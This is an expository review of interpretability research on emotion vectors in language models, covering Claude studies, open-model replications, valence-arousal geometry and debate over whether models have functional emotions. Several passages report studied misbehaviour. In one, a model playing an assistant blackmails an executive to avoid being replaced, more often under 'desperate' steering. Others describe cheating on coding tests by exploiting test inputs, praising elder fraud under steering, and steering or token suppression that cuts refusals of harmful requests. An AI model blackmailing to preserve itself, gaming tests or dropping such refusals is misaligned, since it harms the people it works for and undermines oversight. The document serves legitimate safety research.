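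Better evidence comes from texts where the meaning depends on how the words are combined. "Anna is calm but Ben is frightened" and "Anna is frightened but Ben is calm" contain the same words, so averaging over the words gives the same result for both. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios of this form, each followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. The model kept track of which person felt which emotion. When the text returned to the calm person with a word such as "her", the vector for calm rose in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

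Negation showed a similar difference between layers. At the emotion word itself, "feeling happy" and "not feeling happy" scored about the same in early layers, but in later layers the negated version scored nearly zero. In another test, a user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announces an anniversary party in identical words. Scores on the shared words hardly differed in early layers but did in later ones, and just before the reply "happy" was much higher in the good version. Scores also changed with the seriousness of a situation when only a number was different, such as the dose of a painkiller. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't reproduce the results of this last kind of test.

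The later layers, then, respond to what a text means in context. But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually come with it. If so, the "desperate" vector might represent having run out of options rather than desperation.

Every topic occurs equally often under every emotion, which helps to separate emotion from topic. But the model that wrote the stories chose the details, so a character's situation can differ between emotions as well as his feelings. One topic was finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a "happy" story, the man who finds it has been whistling since he left home. In a "desperate" one, he is there to pawn his belongings because his rent cheque has bounced and his phone has been cut off.

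In one chat that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user asked about a contract but forgot to attach it, and the "surprised" vector's activation jumped at the point in the model's reasoning where the missing file came up. They suggest that the vector may respond to violated assumptions in general. This fits the reading that the vector tracks a type of situation, but it also fits the everyday concept of surprise, which people apply to the same situations. Separating the two would take texts in which either the emotion or its usual situation occurs without the other.

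### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that adding a vector produces the matching emotion in the model's writing. When asked how an unspecified man feels, the model described him as frustrated and defeated. With the "calm" vector added, it described him as calm and content. When they asked "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation, the steered model still answered that it had no context and didn't invent an eviction or a lost ring. This suggests that the vectors carry little of the stories' plots.

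They tested the vectors' influence mainly through the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities of eight kinds, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and had the model choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

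Next they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the words describing the activity activated each emotion vector. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The "hostile" vector showed the opposite relation (r = −0.74).

To test whether the vectors affect the choices, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and added a vector only at the words describing one group. Adding "blissful" raised that group's scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the rating scale used in chess, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors they tried, vectors with higher readings on preferred activities generally made an activity more preferred when added, and the shift closely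 matched the earlier correlation (r = 0.85).

This experiment used a strong steering strength of 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people, and without steering it declined. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212-point shift may therefore come from the model losing track of what it was choosing. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can degrade the model's understanding of its input.

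The result also depends largely on pleasantness. The more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more strongly its vector's readings correlated with the model's preference for an activity (r = 0.76). Core affect alone would predict most of this, so the experiment is better evidence that pleasantness influences the model's choices than that bliss has a different effect from joy or serenity.

The readings predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but for the two vectors tested this way, steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. At other layers, a probe could detect the information, but the model seems to have made little use of it for these choices.

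Steering along vectors such as "desperate" and "calm" also changed how often the model misbehaved in tests, for example by blackmailing someone or cheating on a coding task.

### Whose emotion, and for how long

In most of the 12 messages described earlier, the user's emotion resembles the tone of a suitable reply, so the readings could reflect either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages where the two should differ. In one, the user plans to save on a hotel by driving through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, and the model replies that this is risky. Readings at the end of the user's text had almost no relation to readings at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The colon readings predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than the readings from the user's text did (r = 0.59).

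Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the operative emotion, the one most relevant to the current and upcoming words. For example, a text might describe a woman who gets terrible news in the morning and is still sad at lunch while she reads a joke. Activation of the "sad" vector would be high at the news and could be low at the joke. If her sadness becomes relevant again later, attention can retrieve it from the earlier tokens. The model can therefore write about her consistently without any direction that stays active throughout her sadness.

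They did search for such a direction. They had a model write dialogues that opened with a description giving a character's emotion. The character then showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about a neutral topic, a story or other people. They trained a classifier on the activations from that character's turns to choose the emotion from a list of 15, and tested it on dialogues it had not been trained on.

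| How the character's emotion appeared | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shown naturally | 71% |
| Hidden | 76% |
| Not shown, neutral topic | 39% |
| Not shown, character writes a story | 76% |
| Not shown, character discusses other people | 83% |

Guessing would give under 7%, so the classifier seemed to have found a lasting emotional state. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The held-back dialogues came from the same source and would have shared those peculiarities, so the test could not expose the problem. A lasting state may still exist in a form that a linear probe misses, or only in the stored information that attention draws on.

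The model separately represents the emotions of different speakers in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues between a human and an assistant, setting each one's emotion independently. For each emotion, they computed four vectors, two for the human's emotion and two for the assistant's, with one of each pair measured during the human's turns and the other during the assistant's.

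The vectors for the speaker's emotion and the listener's emotion were each nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. But for any given emotion, the speaker's vector and the listener's vector were almost orthogonal, so adding one to an activation barely changes its score on the other. "Afraid" therefore has at least two directions in this model, one for a frightened speaker and one for a frightened listener. Emotions with similar speaker vectors also tend to have similar listener vectors. The results were similar when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant, so the model does not appear to have separate emotion vectors for its own character.

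The vectors from the stories resemble those for the speaker. While the model is answering a worried user, the "worried" vector from the stories would therefore mostly reflect the emotional tone of the answer. The listener's "worried" vector would be a better way to track the user's state, but it does not represent the listener's emotion alone. Some listener vectors closely resemble the speaker vector for a different emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that they partly represent how the speaker may react.

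Much of this was in place before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. The same vectors gave similar readings in the earlier version, which had only learned to predict text (r = 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones). Assistant training raised readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic". If each vector means the same thing in both versions, as this comparison assumes, the model got its emotion concepts mostly from human writing, which includes far more ordinary talk about emotions than emotion science.

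### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated the work on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The closest match in scale is *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), a self-published study in which Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, wrote the full 205,200 stories. For nine of 12 messages with an implied emotion, the intended vector scored highest of the 12 tested. When a number in a message changed, scores moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. The correlation between vector readings and preferences was also close to the original, with r = −0.71 for "hostile".

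van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two other small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the main line along which the vectors differed matched human ratings of pleasantness about as well as in Claude (r = 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.81). Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found an arrangement by pleasantness and arousal in three more open models with a method based on distances between activations.

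Arousal was harder to recover in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, and the result depended on which model had written the stories. Apertus and Gemma each read both their own stories and the other's. With Apertus's stories, the correlation with human arousal ratings was at most r = 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, still below the 0.66 reported for Claude. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be explained just by each model reading its own writing more easily. An emotion vector depends partly on which model wrote the stories, so a weak result may be due more to the stories than to the model being tested.

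The steering results have not replicated as clearly. When Hong repeated the preference experiment, adding vectors that had correlated with preference made activities less preferred. The vectors' earlier correlations were very strongly related to the shifts from steering, but in the opposite direction (r = −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude), and only three of 35 vectors moved preferences as expected. The shifts were also tiny compared with the range of the model's average scores for the eight kinds of activity, which was nearly 700 points. Adding "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7.

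Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, suggesting that a pleasant vector makes the model reject unsafe activities so firmly that the average over all steered activities falls. An earlier trial with only ten emotions and four kinds of activity fits this explanation, because every emotion had an effect in the expected direction. But Hong added the vector at a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across a range of middle layers and found little effect outside that range. Hong may have steered at the wrong layer, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether Llama uses its emotion vectors.

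There is little other evidence on steering. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test it, and neither did *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which applied the original procedure to a version of Gemma 2 without assistant training. An unsigned project page, *Gemotions*, reports results from one of the misbehaviour tests on Gemma 4 31B. The model misbehaved in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. Both changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 trials per condition, differences of four or five points could easily be chance.

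### Whether a direction can stand for a concept

All these studies rely on the linear representation hypothesis when they treat a direction as a concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against two assumptions that often accompany the hypothesis. The first is that a longer vector means more of the same feature, so doubling the fear vector should produce stronger fear. The second is that adding vectors combines their features, so adding the fear and joy vectors should produce something with elements of both.

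Hewitt found a single vector $v$ that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four multipliers scales it. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. If the first assumption always held, the four multipliers would give weaker and stronger versions of one behaviour. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

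Hewitt found vectors with these odd properties by optimisation, whereas an emotion vector is an average over stories. He anticipates the objection that this difference matters, but sees no reason to consider averages more natural. He argues that averages of activations are strange objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better. He asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. He also grants that some directions may behave linearly.

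Hewitt's experiments show that the same direction can affect a model very differently at different strengths, so a steering result at one strength may not hold at another. They do not show that "afraid" behaves like his vectors, but the effect of "blissful" also changed with strength. As the strength rose, the answers about fraud went from refusal to praise to a change of subject, rather than becoming steadily more blissful. The steering may also have been far stronger than anything that occurs in ordinary text. The "blissful" readings on the 64 activities ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are on the same scale as the steering strengths, the preference experiment added more than ten times the highest reading.

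The objection is weaker against the readings. The tests with negation, changing numbers and two people's emotions used activations that the model produced by itself, and the scores changed with the meaning of the text. These tests need only the weak version of the hypothesis to hold, over the range that ordinary text covers. There is therefore better evidence that an emotion concept can be read from a direction than that adding the direction adds the emotion.

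## Valence, arousal and the circumplex: what the geometry shows

Researchers can also compare emotion vectors with one another. In Claude, the vectors for joy and excitement point in similar directions, and the vector for sadness points away from both. Several groups have found that the overall arrangement resembles the circumplex, a diagram from psychology that places emotion words around a circle according to how pleasant and how activated each emotion is. To interpret this resemblance, we need to know what psychologists were arranging when they first drew the circle.

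### How Russell obtained the circle

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that two scales were enough to describe moods, one running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. In the 1970s, most psychologists who studied self-reported moods had treated them as six to twelve independent scales, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. Russell mapped 28 words, including "happy", "alarmed", "droopy" and "at ease", in four ways, three of which used only people's judgements about the words.

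In the first study, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. They also arranged the eight category names around a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, and most of the others came close. He then gave each category an angle, starting with pleasure at 0° and continuing around the circle in steps of 45°. For each word, he averaged the angles of the categories students had chosen.

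For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure (0°), eight chose excitement (45°), two chose arousal (90°) and five chose contentment (315°). If each choice is an arrow one unit long, the arrows add up to

$$x = 21 + 8\cos 45^\circ + 5\cos 45^\circ \approx 30.2, \qquad y = 2 + 8\sin 45^\circ - 5\sin 45^\circ \approx 4.1,$$

which gives an angle of about 7.8°. "Happy" therefore lies close to pleasure, slightly towards excitement. Nobody had to feel happy to produce this result.

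This method assumes a circle, so Russell also used one that doesn't. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words by similarity into 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups. Russell then used multidimensional scaling to map the words, placing those that were often grouped together as close to each other as the overall fit allowed. One dimension fitted badly (a misfit score of 0.288), two fitted much better (0.073), and a third improved the fit only slightly (0.053). The words again formed a rough circle. Direct ratings of each word's pleasantness and arousal gave nearly the same picture.

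In the fourth study, Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of a long list of adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He then looked for the principal components of their answers, the combinations of words along which the students differed most. The first two accounted for 45.8% of the variation, and the words plotted on them formed another rough circle. When he kept five components, "angry" and "annoyed" had one to themselves, and "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid" had another. Russell preferred the two-component description because the five components were related to one another and could themselves be summarised in two dimensions.

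Judgements about words might reveal only what the words mean. Russell agreed that his first three studies showed how ordinary people think about emotion, but he argued that the same structure shapes what they feel. In his view, a person becomes aware of an emotion only after interpreting her own state with the concepts she also uses to read other people's faces and understand their words, so her feelings would have the same structure as her vocabulary.

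This argument assumes someone who has a state to interpret. A language model could learn the structure of the vocabulary without having such a state, because it learned from text written by people who already think about emotions in this way. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, concluded that the same two dimensions appear in self-reported feelings, in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of facial expressions. A model whose vectors have these dimensions therefore matches all three, so the match alone can't show that it has learned more than the vocabulary.

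### The largest components in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 emotion vectors they built from Claude's stories. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among the vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

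The researchers then compared these components with ratings from a human study, using the 45 emotion words that appeared in both lists. The first component correlated with ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81 and the second with ratings of arousal at r = 0.66. The researchers found the components without using the ratings, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the two dimensions stand out on their own.

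A correlation of 0.81 is less specific than it may seem, though. Suppose a component registers only whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, so that bliss and mild contentment get the same value. If human ratings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, how well would this crude component match them? The ratings lie 1/2 from the midpoint on average and have a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the correlation is

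$$r = \frac{1/2}{1/\sqrt{3}} = \frac{\sqrt 3}{2} \approx 0.87 .$$

This calculation shows that a model's component can correlate highly with pleasantness without grading emotions as finely as people do when they rate bliss above contentment. The calculation isn't from Sofroniew and colleagues, whose component does take intermediate values.

The two components also leave 59% of the variation unexplained. The comparable figure for Russell's self-reports was 54%, but he attributed part of that to measurement error. Averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion should greatly reduce such error in Claude's emotion vectors, so much of what distinguishes them from one another lies outside the plane of the circumplex.

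### Axes fitted to a model's own ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal using GoEmotions, a large collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations at the last token of the comments with that label, then subtracted the same average for neutral comments. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

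They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion labels for pleasantness and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. Llama rated anger −0.67 for pleasantness and 0.87 for arousal, for instance, and relief 0.67 and 0. Sun and colleagues then searched the emotion vectors for directions that reproduced these ratings. If $Z$ lists where each emotion lies on the vectors' principal components and $y$ lists the ratings, they chose the weights $\beta$ that minimise

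$$\lVert Z\beta - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the weighted components are from reproducing the ratings. The second, which penalises large weights, makes the method, called ridge regression, less likely to fit noise in the data. In Llama, positions along the fitted valence axis correlated with the model's ratings at r = 0.97, and positions along the arousal axis at r = 0.87. The correlations in the Qwen models were similar for valence and slightly lower for arousal.

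Sun and colleagues calculated both figures on the same 27 labels they used to fit the axes. They report no test on held-out labels, and they don't state how many components they used or how large the penalty was. These details matter with so few labels. After centring, 27 vectors have at most 26 principal components, and an unpenalised regression on all 26 would reproduce any set of ratings perfectly, even random numbers. With ten components unrelated to the ratings, the correlation would still typically be about 0.6. A penalty reduces this problem, but how much depends on its size.

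The valence result doesn't depend heavily on the fit. The first principal component alone correlated with Llama's pleasantness ratings at 0.89 in one layer and above 0.80 in most of the middle layers. For arousal, the best single component reached only 0.54, and combining several raised the correlation to 0.87.

A second check also suggests that the arousal axis is less secure. Sun and colleagues repeated the fit using human ratings of the labels instead of the models' own. In Llama, the correlation for arousal rose to 0.95. The old and new valence axes were closely aligned in every model, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). For arousal, the researchers report only that the similarity was above 0.65 in every layer, so the two axes could be up to 49° apart. Real differences between the two sets of ratings may explain part of this gap, but it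 also suggests that 27 labels are too few to fix one arousal direction precisely.

Sun and colleagues tested the axes on new material, using 44,728 English words that people had rated for pleasantness (valence) and arousal. They ran each word through Llama by itself and measured its position on the two axes. At the best layers, these positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Based on the squared correlations, the axes account for about 50% of the variation in the valence ratings and 5% in the arousal ratings.

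Most of these words don't name emotions, so the test is harder than predicting the ratings of a few omitted emotion labels. It supports a general direction for pleasantness in Llama but gives much weaker support to one for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context that a single word can't supply. This may partly explain the weaker result, but the human raters also judged words rather than situations.

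### How round the circle is

When Sun and colleagues plotted the 27 emotion vectors on the two axes, they saw a circle. To measure how round it was, they fitted a circle to the points and divided the points' mean distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. If every point were exactly on the circle, the standard deviation would be zero and the score infinite. They report scores for one layer of each model, with 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for the smaller Qwen model and 2.76 for the larger one.

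They give no baseline for these scores, so the comparison that follows is separate arithmetic and not a result from their paper. Suppose the points don't form a ring at all and are spread evenly over a filled disc of radius $R$. There is more room near the edge than near the middle, so the density of points at distance $r$ from the centre is $2r/R^2$. The mean distance is then $2R/3$ and the mean squared distance is $R^2/2$, which gives

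$$\text{variance} = \frac{R^2}{2} - \frac{4R^2}{9} = \frac{R^2}{18}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2R/3}{R/\sqrt{18}} = 2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.83 .$$

The larger Qwen model scores slightly below a filled disc, and the smaller one slightly above. Llama's score of 4.08 matches that of a ring whose hole is a little over a third of its outer diameter.

This baseline is approximate because it assumes a very large number of points and measures distances from the disc's true centre. With 27 random points, the score would typically vary by about 0.4 or 0.5 in either direction. Sun and colleagues also chose each centre to fit the points, which tends to make the distances more equal and raise the score, even for a random scatter. The scores for the two Qwen models are therefore weak evidence of a ring. Llama's score is more suggestive, but it should be compared with the scores of many sets of 27 random points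 put through the same fitting procedure.

A high score doesn't show that the points are spread all the way around a circle, either. Llama rated 24 of the 27 labels above zero for arousal. Only disappointment and sadness were below zero, and no label was both pleasant and calm. On a graph, the ratings form a rough arch with a gap at the lower right. Yet the same circle-fitting procedure gives them a score of about 5.7, higher than the score for any of the three models' emotion vectors.

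This matters because Sun and colleagues chose the axes to reproduce those ratings. They correctly point out that a circle wasn't guaranteed, since the ratings concern labels while the vectors come from comments. But a fit with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 will still carry over much of the shape of the ratings, so the roundness is only weak evidence that the vectors form a circle by themselves.

### A V shape in the same comments

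Choi and Weber, in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit collection and found a different shape. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose an emotion label for each comment, and kept the activations only where the model's label matched the human readers' label, which was about 19% of comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two emotions. If the classifier for joy and love makes more errors than the one for joy and disgust, joy lies closer to love than to disgust.

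They mapped these distances using multidimensional scaling, the technique Russell had used on his students' groupings. Neutral comments lay near the point of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber note that psychologists increasingly describe emotion ratings as V-shaped because very pleasant and very unpleasant states both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones.

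The circle and the V may differ mainly because of researchers' choice of words. The lower half of Russell's circle contains "sleepy", "tired", "droopy", "bored", "calm" and "serene". GoEmotions has none of these labels, and its nearest term for a pleasant, calm state is "relief". Without such words, the bottom of the circle is largely missing, and what remains can look like an arch or a V. Many English speakers wouldn't count "sleepy" as an emotion, so even the human circle depends partly on which words researchers decide to include.

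Choi and Weber tested whether each layer's map of emotions matched human ratings of pleasantness and arousal better than chance. They rotated and resized the map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times and repeated the fit each time. A layer passed if its real names fitted better than about 95% of the shuffled ones. In Gemma, 36 of 42 layers passed, compared with about two expected by chance. In Mistral, 17 of 32 passed, including all of the last 14. In the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, 34 of 80 passed.

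These results make an accidental resemblance unlikely, although neighbouring layers share much of their information and so aren't separate experiments. But a layer can pass the shuffle test without matching both valence and arousal. A map that separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones could beat most shuffles even if it placed them almost at random for arousal.

The maps may also partly reflect the answers the models were about to give. The researchers kept only comments where the model's answer agreed with the label, so the emotion in the text always matched the word the model would produce. They analysed wrong answers separately. When a model answered "anger" to a comment labelled "sadness", for example, its activations lay between the two emotions, slightly closer to the human label in early layers and slightly closer to the model's answer in late ones. In Mistral and LLaMA, the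 layers that matched human ratings were mostly near the end, so some of the match may come from relations among the answer words.

The two-dimensional maps also leave out most of the variation in the distances. Choi and Weber calculated a participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions share the variation. It would be 2 if all the variation lay evenly in a plane, but for Gemma it was about 17. That is close to the maximum, because their analysis of Gemma covered the 20 categories with enough correct answers, and 20 points can spread over at most 19 dimensions.

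The distance measure helps explain this. Gemma's classifiers were over 90% accurate on average in every layer, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart. Three points at equal distances from one another form a triangle, four form a pyramid, and each additional point requires another dimension. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and variation unrelated to emotion. They claim that an affective pattern stands out against the rest, not that emotion in these models has only two dimensions. They also drew the maps without classifiers, from the angles between average activations, and again found a broad match with human ratings.

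### From the same geometry to the same categories

The three studies used different models and measurements, and all of them found that pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie apart. Arousal was weaker or less directly tested in each. These results do not show that the models sort emotions into the categories that people use, because two systems could place the average case of fear at the same point and still differ in which cases they classify as fear. One might include both a hiker who jumps back from a stick and a shopkeeper who worries for weeks about a tax inspection, while the other might include only the hiker.

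The geometry may not require a language model. Sofroniew and colleagues write that they don't find it particularly surprising, and that a simple embedding model might produce a similar structure from their stories or from the emotion words alone. Barenholtz sorted emotional stories using static word vectors, which are simple embeddings that record only word associations, and they did well enough to make this plausible. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a basic check that their vectors carry emotional information.

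The best evidence against this objection comes from steering experiments. Claude's choices between activities shifted when researchers added the "blissful" or "hostile" vector, whereas a list of word associations has no behaviour to change. Choi and Weber instructed LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to "Write one sentence" and steered it towards joy or anger. Three people rated the tone of 80 of the sentences from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive), without knowing how each had been steered. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29 and those steered towards anger 1.08. However, the angry sentences averaged only 2.43 out of 10 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. The results show that the anger direction affects the tone of the output, but not that it represents anger rather than abusive language.

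Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence and arousal axes and used automatic tools to score the resulting text on scales from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis raised the text's pleasantness by up to 0.75 points or lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50, but steering the other way lowered it by only 0.16. Steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to rate strongly pleasant and unpleasant language as more arousing.

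The axes affected refusals as well as tone. Llama normally refused 86.5% of a test set of harmful requests, and moderately strong steering towards higher arousal reduced this to 59.5%. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues trace much of the change to individual words. Llama began 77% of its refusals with "I can't", and steering towards higher arousal made words typical of refusals less likely. When the researchers prevented the model from updating the probabilities of 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. The arousal axis therefore influences what Llama does, but partly because refusals and helpful answers use different words.

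The two axes also don't easily explain the effects of individual emotion vectors. Adding the excitement vector at the same strength raised refusals to 93.8%. If an emotion's effect were just the sum of its valence and arousal, this vector should have lowered refusals, because Llama gave excitement the highest arousal rating of all 27 labels. The joy and sadness vectors also raised refusals, to 95.5% and 98.5%, even though joy is pleasant and sadness is unpleasant. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues measured each emotion against neutral comments, so every emotion vector includes whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. They removed this common part before fitting the axes.

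Steering therefore answers only part of the embedding objection. It gives good evidence that models use information about pleasantness, and some evidence that they use information about arousal. It doesn't show that they divide emotions into the same categories as people, because a model could use both dimensions without having a separate category for fear.

Fear and anger are the clearest example. Llama rated fear −0.70 for pleasantness and 0.80 for arousal, and anger −0.67 and 0.87. The table gives the straight-line distances between some of Llama's ratings, calculated from the ratings Sun and colleagues published. The distances themselves don't appear in their paper.

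| Pair of labels | Distance in the plane |
|---|---|
| Fear and anger | 0.08 |
| Anger and annoyance | 0.19 |
| Fear and nervousness | 0.21 |
| Anger and joy | 1.57 |

In this plane, anger is closer to fear than to annoyance, which English speakers commonly treat as a mild form of anger. Fear is closer to anger than to nervousness. A rule that used only pleasantness and arousal to separate fear from anger would misclassify many cases, because the gap between the two emotions is very small and individual cases vary. Measuring pleasantness and arousal more accurately wouldn't help, because the two emotions are similar in both. "Afraid" and "angry" are also close together on Russell's maps of human judgements.

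Russell knew that some studies had found further dimensions, such as whether a person feels dominant or submissive, but he thought these described the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the emotion itself. Everyday emotion categories, however, depend on causes and consequences. A man who shouts at the driver who nearly hit him and a man who runs from the car may be equally upset and activated, but English speakers would call the first angry and the second afraid. A model that follows this usage must represent the difference outside the plane of valence and arousal.

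## Whether discrete vectors show discrete emotions

Claude has separate vectors for "afraid" and "angry", even though people and models rate the two emotions as nearly equal in pleasantness and arousal. It is tempting to infer that the model has distinct states of fear and anger, much as basic-emotion theorists think people do. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same vectors. With one unstated premise filled in (the third), their argument is:

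1. In people, cases of one emotion do not share a uniform pattern of brain activity. Fear differs between people and situations, because each episode depends on how the person appraises what is happening.
2. Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion.
3. If the vectors were emotional states like those of people, they would vary as people's do.
4. The vectors are therefore better described as learned representations of emotion concepts than as the states those concepts refer to.

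The first premise relies on brain-imaging research such as the meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, though the evidence from such research is divided. Sofroniew and colleagues say something close to the conclusion themselves, but they also claim that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that these concepts make it express itself and behave as a person influenced by an emotion would. Goldenberg and Gross dispute this further claim because they think an emotion has to do more than this.

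### Whether an emotion vector reorganises processing

When people become afraid, they attend more narrowly to the threat, decide faster and remember emotional material better, and their bodies prepare for action. These changes last longer than a reflex but fade when the situation resolves. Goldenberg and Gross count these changes as part of the emotion, not as its consequences. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. In their view, a group facing a common threat can have collective fear if its members turn their attention to the threat and the group decides faster. But they hold that Claude's emotion vectors only change what Claude writes, as any other feature of the context would.

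The steering experiments provide a partial answer. In one, Claude plays an assistant called Alex that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to attempt blackmail. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. That strength is a tenth of the one used in the preference experiment, so the model is less likely to have lost track of the situation.

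Pleasantness doesn't explain these results, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at a strength of 0.1 the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that extreme anger disrupted its planning. However, strong steering can degrade a model's behaviour in general, so this case is harder to interpret.

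In another experiment, researchers gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one task, the unsteered model concluded that the speed test was unreasonable, while the steered model looked through the test inputs for a pattern to exploit, with no visible emotion in its reasoning. The vector therefore seems to have changed how the model approached the problem and not just its tone.

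Goldenberg and Gross ask for evidence of changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of responses. The experiments give good evidence that responses change in type and likelihood, but little evidence about attention or speed. An emotion vector could change attention even though a transformer's layers and weights are fixed, because how much each token draws on earlier ones depends on the activations. Goldenberg and Gross overlook this when they argue that attention can't narrow because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Researchers could measure changes in attention, and also check whether a steered model reasons for longer or shorter before acting. Sofroniew and colleagues report neither measurement, so the second test is mostly still open.

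It is also unclear whether the changes last as they would in an emotion. In the steered trials, the researchers added the vector throughout, so they supplied the persistence themselves. In one unsteered coding transcript, readings on "desperate" rose as attempts failed and fell after the model found a shortcut, which resembles an emotional episode. But Sofroniew and colleagues generally found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next words. They list this as a difference from human emotion, along with the lack of a body and of a single first-person perspective. They add that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a transformer, because it can look back at earlier tokens. Goldenberg and Gross would have to decide whether repeatedly looking up the same emotion counts as a sustained change.

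*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that steering shows that the model uses these representations, but doesn't show that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act together, as an emotion does.

### Representing an emotion, attributing it and having it

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes four cases because research on valence in language models often conflates them. A woman who learns that her friend's father has died can judge that the death is bad, and she can think that her friend is sad. If she is an actor, she can play a grieving daughter that evening. She can also be sad herself. All four cases involve something negative, but only the last is a valenced state, meaning one that is pleasant or unpleasant to be in.

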